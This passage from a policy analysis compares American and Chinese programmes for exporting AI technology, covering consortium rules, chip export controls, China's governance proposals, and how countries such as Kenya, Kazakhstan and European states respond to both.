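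Their closest precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. President Biden promoted it in a 2021 executive order after serious attacks on software suppliers, and federal purchasing rules encouraged companies to produce one. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide rule that software suppliers must attest to secure development practices, and let each agency decide what to ask for. A label that depends on government buyers could lose its main support in the same way, unless enough private customers already expected it.

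## American and Chinese programmes to export AI

Most countries that want AI for their hospitals, schools or police have to buy at least part of it abroad. The American and Chinese governments compete to supply it, and officials in both capitals expect sales to bring influence over the buyer's rules. If the deployment claim is right, countries that build on American or Chinese systems should also gradually adopt the seller's safety practices.

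### What the American programme sells

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. The order, as quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, aims to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". A notice in the Federal Register (2025) told companies to propose a complete package of AI technology and to specify the countries they wanted to sell it to, who would build and run the data centres, and the federal help they wanted.

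The Commerce Department began accepting proposals in April 2026. Companies had to apply as a consortium led by an American firm, and their package had to cover five layers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) limits where each layer can come from and uses the legal term "country of concern", which includes China.

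| Layer | Examples | Limits on origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, cloud services | Normally at least 51% American by value; suppliers from countries of concern must be disclosed |
| Data | Systems for preparing and labelling data | No suppliers from countries of concern |
| Models | Language models | Normally owned at least 51% by Americans; no open-weight models from countries of concern |
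| Security | Protection for models and systems | No suppliers from countries of concern |
| Applications | Software for health care, farming or government | No suppliers from countries of concern |

These limits exclude Qwen and DeepSeek, no matter how well they suit a buyer. An open-weight model from a friendly country can qualify if an American company deploys and supports it. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can also be the main supplier of models or hardware, but only in its home country.

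The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) describes two kinds of consortium in the programme. A pre-set consortium is a standing team whose package goes on a menu that American officials show to foreign buyers. An on-demand consortium forms for a particular deal and needs to cover only the layers the deal requires.

The Commerce Department received 78 applications for the menu, three times what it had expected, according to Commerce official David Fogel in IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). But *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis by the Berlin think tank GPPi, cites a Politico report in which former Commerce officials said they had expected far more.

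On 16 November the department approved its first 33 packages. INDIA New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026) reports that 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead them. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) says the package from Salesforce, a business software company, runs on Salesforce's cloud and combines the company's AI models with other developers' models. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term the government now uses for AI. Applications for on-demand deals opened on 30 November.

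A place on the menu brings introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licences and priority referrals for federal finance, but it does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Such approvals would add little to American influence, because Microsoft and IBM were already selling abroad.

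### Which rules the buyer accepts

Applicants had to describe how they would protect privacy and secure their systems, and to name the cybersecurity standards they would follow, such as those of NIST or a comparable foreign framework. Buyers of a package should therefore receive some American security practices by default.

However, proposals don't have to cover tests for dangerous abilities or how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, and the criteria for judging proposals don't include them either. Those safeguards depend on whose model is in the package. A ministry that buys a package containing Claude gets the results of Anthropic's testing, while one whose package uses a smaller developer's model may get much less, though the American government supports both packages.

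The United States is much stricter about chips. Under an agreement announced on 23 November, it will allow up to 300,000 advanced chips to go to Qatar by the end of 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's national AI company can have 100,000, and the rest are for data centres in Qatar run by American companies. The agreement restricts who can enter the buildings or use the chips remotely, and requires identity checks on customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, will monitor compliance.

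The same bureau had tightened the rules for other countries four days earlier. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's parent company is American and meets reporting requirements.

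These rules are enforced, which is the strongest degree of success, but they spread a narrow norm. A data centre in Qatar or Brazil must keep Chinese companies from using its chips to train advanced models, but it can still run a model that nobody has tested for its ability to help with biological weapons. In *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), the law firm Simpson Thacher thought Washington might go further and make chip licences conditional on dropping Chinese AI.

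G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about secure and responsible AI. Within a year G42 had published one of the more complete frontier safety frameworks. The investment may have encouraged this, though G42 had its own reasons to reassure foreign customers.

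### What China offers

Premier Li Qiang presented China's approach in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, three days after Trump signed the American order. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan has 13 points, including shared infrastructure, open-source cooperation, training for poorer countries, risk assessment and support for developing AI standards through the ITU, ISO and IEC. Countries can buy Chinese technology without adopting these proposals.

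Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which is headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement a year later. Nine more joined within a month, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the organization's aims as promoting open-source collaboration, narrowing digital divides and making AI safe and accessible. These aims are too broad to determine how a member should treat any particular model.

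China promotes digital sovereignty more clearly than any other principle. In a position paper sent to a United Nations meeting in July 2026, it argued that every country has the right to choose its own path in developing digital technology. This appeals to governments that resent American or European conditions. The principle also limits what China can ask of them, because a supplier that promises not to interfere cannot easily demand that customers adopt its safety rules.

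China's practical offer includes 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries, according to Chinese state media, though nobody has independently confirmed the figure. In September 2026 China also proposed an open-source AI community to BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, India and South Africa. Training could matter more than either organisation in the long run. Jeffrey Ding argues that large numbers of ordinary engineers spread a technology, and engineers who learn on Chinese tools may prefer them later.

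China has been financing digital infrastructure for much longer. In Senegal, Huawei built a national data centre with a Chinese loan, and in 2021 President Macky Sall ordered the government to move its data there. The Senegalese state, rather than Huawei, operates the centre, which let Sall present the project as a gain in sovereignty.

In October 2026, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls, including some on models, agents and computing clusters. Exporters must register such exports in advance until the final list takes effect, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026). AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

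The distinction is awkward for a government that promotes digital sovereignty. If a foreign ministry wanted to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers, where it could control the data, the supplier might need Beijing's permission. The ministry could use the same model without that permission by sending its data to the supplier. The problem does not arise with published open-weight models, which the draft exempts.

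### Does the seller's system come with the equipment?

Many American officials and analysts describe China's technology exports as digital authoritarianism, meaning that Beijing exports its methods of political control along with its hardware. In *The Beijing Effect* (2021), the legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz argued instead that China's influence over how other countries govern data comes from both Chinese supply and foreign demand. Chinese companies supply cables, data centres and networks, while governments in poorer countries want this infrastructure and find China's emphasis on state control of data attractive.

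The Beijing effect depends largely on what the buyer's government chooses to imitate, whereas the Brussels effect occurs when companies follow European rules to keep European customers. Erie and Streinz used Pakistan as their main example, and one country can show how the process might work but not how common it is. It is also hard to separate Chinese influence from ideas that many governments already hold. For example, Russia passed a law in 2014 requiring companies to keep Russians' personal data in the country, three years before China's main cybersecurity law took effect.

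Iginio Gagliardone, a media scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand, used years of fieldwork in African countries to test the idea that China exports its internet model. In *China, Africa, and the Future of the Internet* (2019), he reported that Chinese companies and lenders had mostly supported the local government's existing plans. In Ethiopia, the Chinese company ZTE provided $1.5 billion in credit from 2006 to help a state monopoly extend the telephone network without giving up control of it. In Kenya, Chinese companies worked in a competitive market, and the internet remained much freer.

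Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab showed that Ethiopia also used spyware from European companies to target its critics, so its government did not need a Chinese supplier to acquire tools of repression. But Gagliardone's finding is only partly reassuring, because a cheap loan that helps a repressive government do what it already wanted still gives that government more power over its people.

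Two broader surveys support the view that demand matters. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, used public records to identify AI surveillance in 75 of 176 countries. Chinese technology was in use in 63 of them and American technology in 32. About half of the advanced democracies used AI surveillance, a larger share than among the most closed autocracies. Feldstein did not separate lawful uses from abuse, so his counts measure only how far the technology had spread. A 2020 Brookings Institution paper by Sheena Greitens counted more than 80 countries with Chinese surveillance platforms and stressed that many had bought them to deal with crime and other local problems.

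The best evidence for a link between Chinese exports and repression comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. The paper compiles data on international sales of facial recognition and compares buyers by how democratic they were. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy the technology from China, especially in years of unrest. There was no such pattern in AI bought from the United States, or in other advanced technologies bought from China. Purchases of Chinese facial recognition also coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyer's political institutions.

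The cameras may not have caused that decline, since a ruler who is losing support may buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year for the same reason. The study still suggests that Chinese suppliers are unusually useful to such rulers, which qualifies Gagliardone's picture of a supplier that adapts to any customer. The disagreement is mainly about whether China creates the demand for control or meets it, and most of the evidence suggests that it meets existing demand.

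### Two countries that bought from several suppliers

Kenya's purchase of Chinese surveillance technology did not keep it from modelling its data protection law largely on the EU's. In the mid-2010s, Huawei and the Kenyan operator Safaricom built a police surveillance network with about 1,800 cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa. Kenya's parliament passed the data protection law in 2019. In May 2025 the High Court used it to order Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, to delete eye scans it had collected from Kenyans in return for cryptocurrency.

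Kenya bought Chinese cameras, wrote a law modelled on European law and enforced it against Worldcoin, an American company. Because the law exempts national security, it restrains Worldcoin more easily than it restrains the police who use Huawei's cameras. The Kenyan government made that exemption, and governments that buy only Western equipment make similar ones.

Kazakhstan has dealt more extensively than most countries with both the United States and China. Researchers at Nazarbayev University built a Kazakh language model on Meta's Llama, and the government opened a supercomputer with Nvidia chips in 2025. That November President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed an AI law that bans manipulative systems and the scoring of people by their social behaviour, much as the EU's AI Act does. It is too early to say how strictly officials will enforce it.

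In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. It then joined China's new organisation, and in August it was the only country known to belong to both, according to Reuters. The State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed a related American statement on AI, warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It argued that membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with initiatives that had conflicting expectations.

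The threat to expel Kazakhstan was weaker than it sounded. The Next Web's *Pax Silica* (2026) notes that the group is non-binding and that members mainly gain access to shared investment projects. Washington had also courted Kazakhstan for its minerals, which advanced chips depend on, and expelling it would mean giving them up. By late August the State Department had not sent the letter. A country without minerals or a large market would find it harder to refuse.

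### Europe and the search for a third option

European governments have more money than Kazakhstan but face similar choices. GPPi offers two readings of the American programme and thinks the truth is a mixture. On the first, the administration has no clear plan, its departments disagree about whether to promote or restrict exports, and companies may use the scheme to get help with sales they would have made anyway. On the second, the programme is an aggressive trade policy that could tie access to scarce chips to buying American technology at every layer. In one week in November, Washington approved 33 packages for export and put new licence requirements on chips for five countries, which fits GPPi's view well.

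GPPi expects Washington to concentrate more on markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, where Chinese companies are already strong, than on Europe. It advises European governments to decide which layers of the AI stack they can build themselves, where to cooperate with countries in a similar position, and where to accept dependence. Supporting suppliers that are neither American nor Chinese would give Europe more freedom, but it would cost more and, for now, mean using weaker technology.

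European companies may prefer to join the programme. Nokia, Ericsson, Siemens and SAP were among those that showed interest when the Commerce Department asked for comments. France's Mistral could supply the models in a package for France, but not in one for Germany. That would keep a French company's defaults in the system while leaving most of the hardware American.

European countries already share the cost of some supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC, and researchers and companies across Europe can use them. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, opened in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Sharing the cost gives smaller countries access to a machine they could not afford alone, but they still depend on an American supplier for the chips.

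Switzerland tried an alternative to American and Chinese models. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model whose training data and methods they documented publicly. They excluded web pages whose owners had asked for them not to be used, which few leading developers do. Apertus could not compete with the best American or Chinese models, and its developers also used Nvidia chips to train it.

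Demand for such alternatives may help China first. Saif Khan, a former American official, told a panel that calls for AI sovereignty would probably lead much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models over American frontier models, at least at the margin (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)). A government that has downloaded an open-weight model does not have to worry that Washington will cut off its access.

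### How hard is it to leave?

Critics of both programmes warn of a "tech trap", in which a country accepts a cheap or superior foreign system, builds public services on it, and then cannot refuse when the supplier raises the price or adds political conditions. Whether this happens depends on which layer the country has bought.

Models are the easiest layer to replace, as African developers found when they moved between Chinese and American ones. Network equipment is much harder to replace. The British government estimated that its 2020 restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. The United States needed about $5 billion to help mostly small, rural operators replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. Operators in both countries could switch suppliers, but only slowly and with a government willing to force them to.

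A full-stack package could tie the AI model, which is otherwise easy to replace, to layers that are harder to replace. If one consortium supplies a country's chips, cloud, data systems and applications, replacing the model may mean changing software in the other layers as well. The American rules let customers take only some of a package's layers, so a cautious buyer could rent American computing power, keep its data in a common format and choose its own model.

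A country importing AI would still depend on whoever controls the chips, as Malaysia discovered. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, then withdrew the remarks the next day as American officials reacted. That July Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips, a step Washington had wanted to keep the chips from reaching China. The prospect of losing access to chips probably explains this change in practice. Even so, the new American rule of November 2026 put Malaysia among the five countries for which exporters need licences.

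Huawei could not yet offer Malaysia or Qatar an equal alternative. In June 2025 an American official, Jeffrey Kessler, estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, nearly all for customers in China. Washington has agreed to let 300,000 go to Qatar alone by the end of 2028. Huawei has been expanding production since Kessler's estimate, but its customers abroad would have to accept weaker chips and unfamiliar software. Until it can export in large numbers, a government that dislikes American conditions on chips must either accept them or build less.
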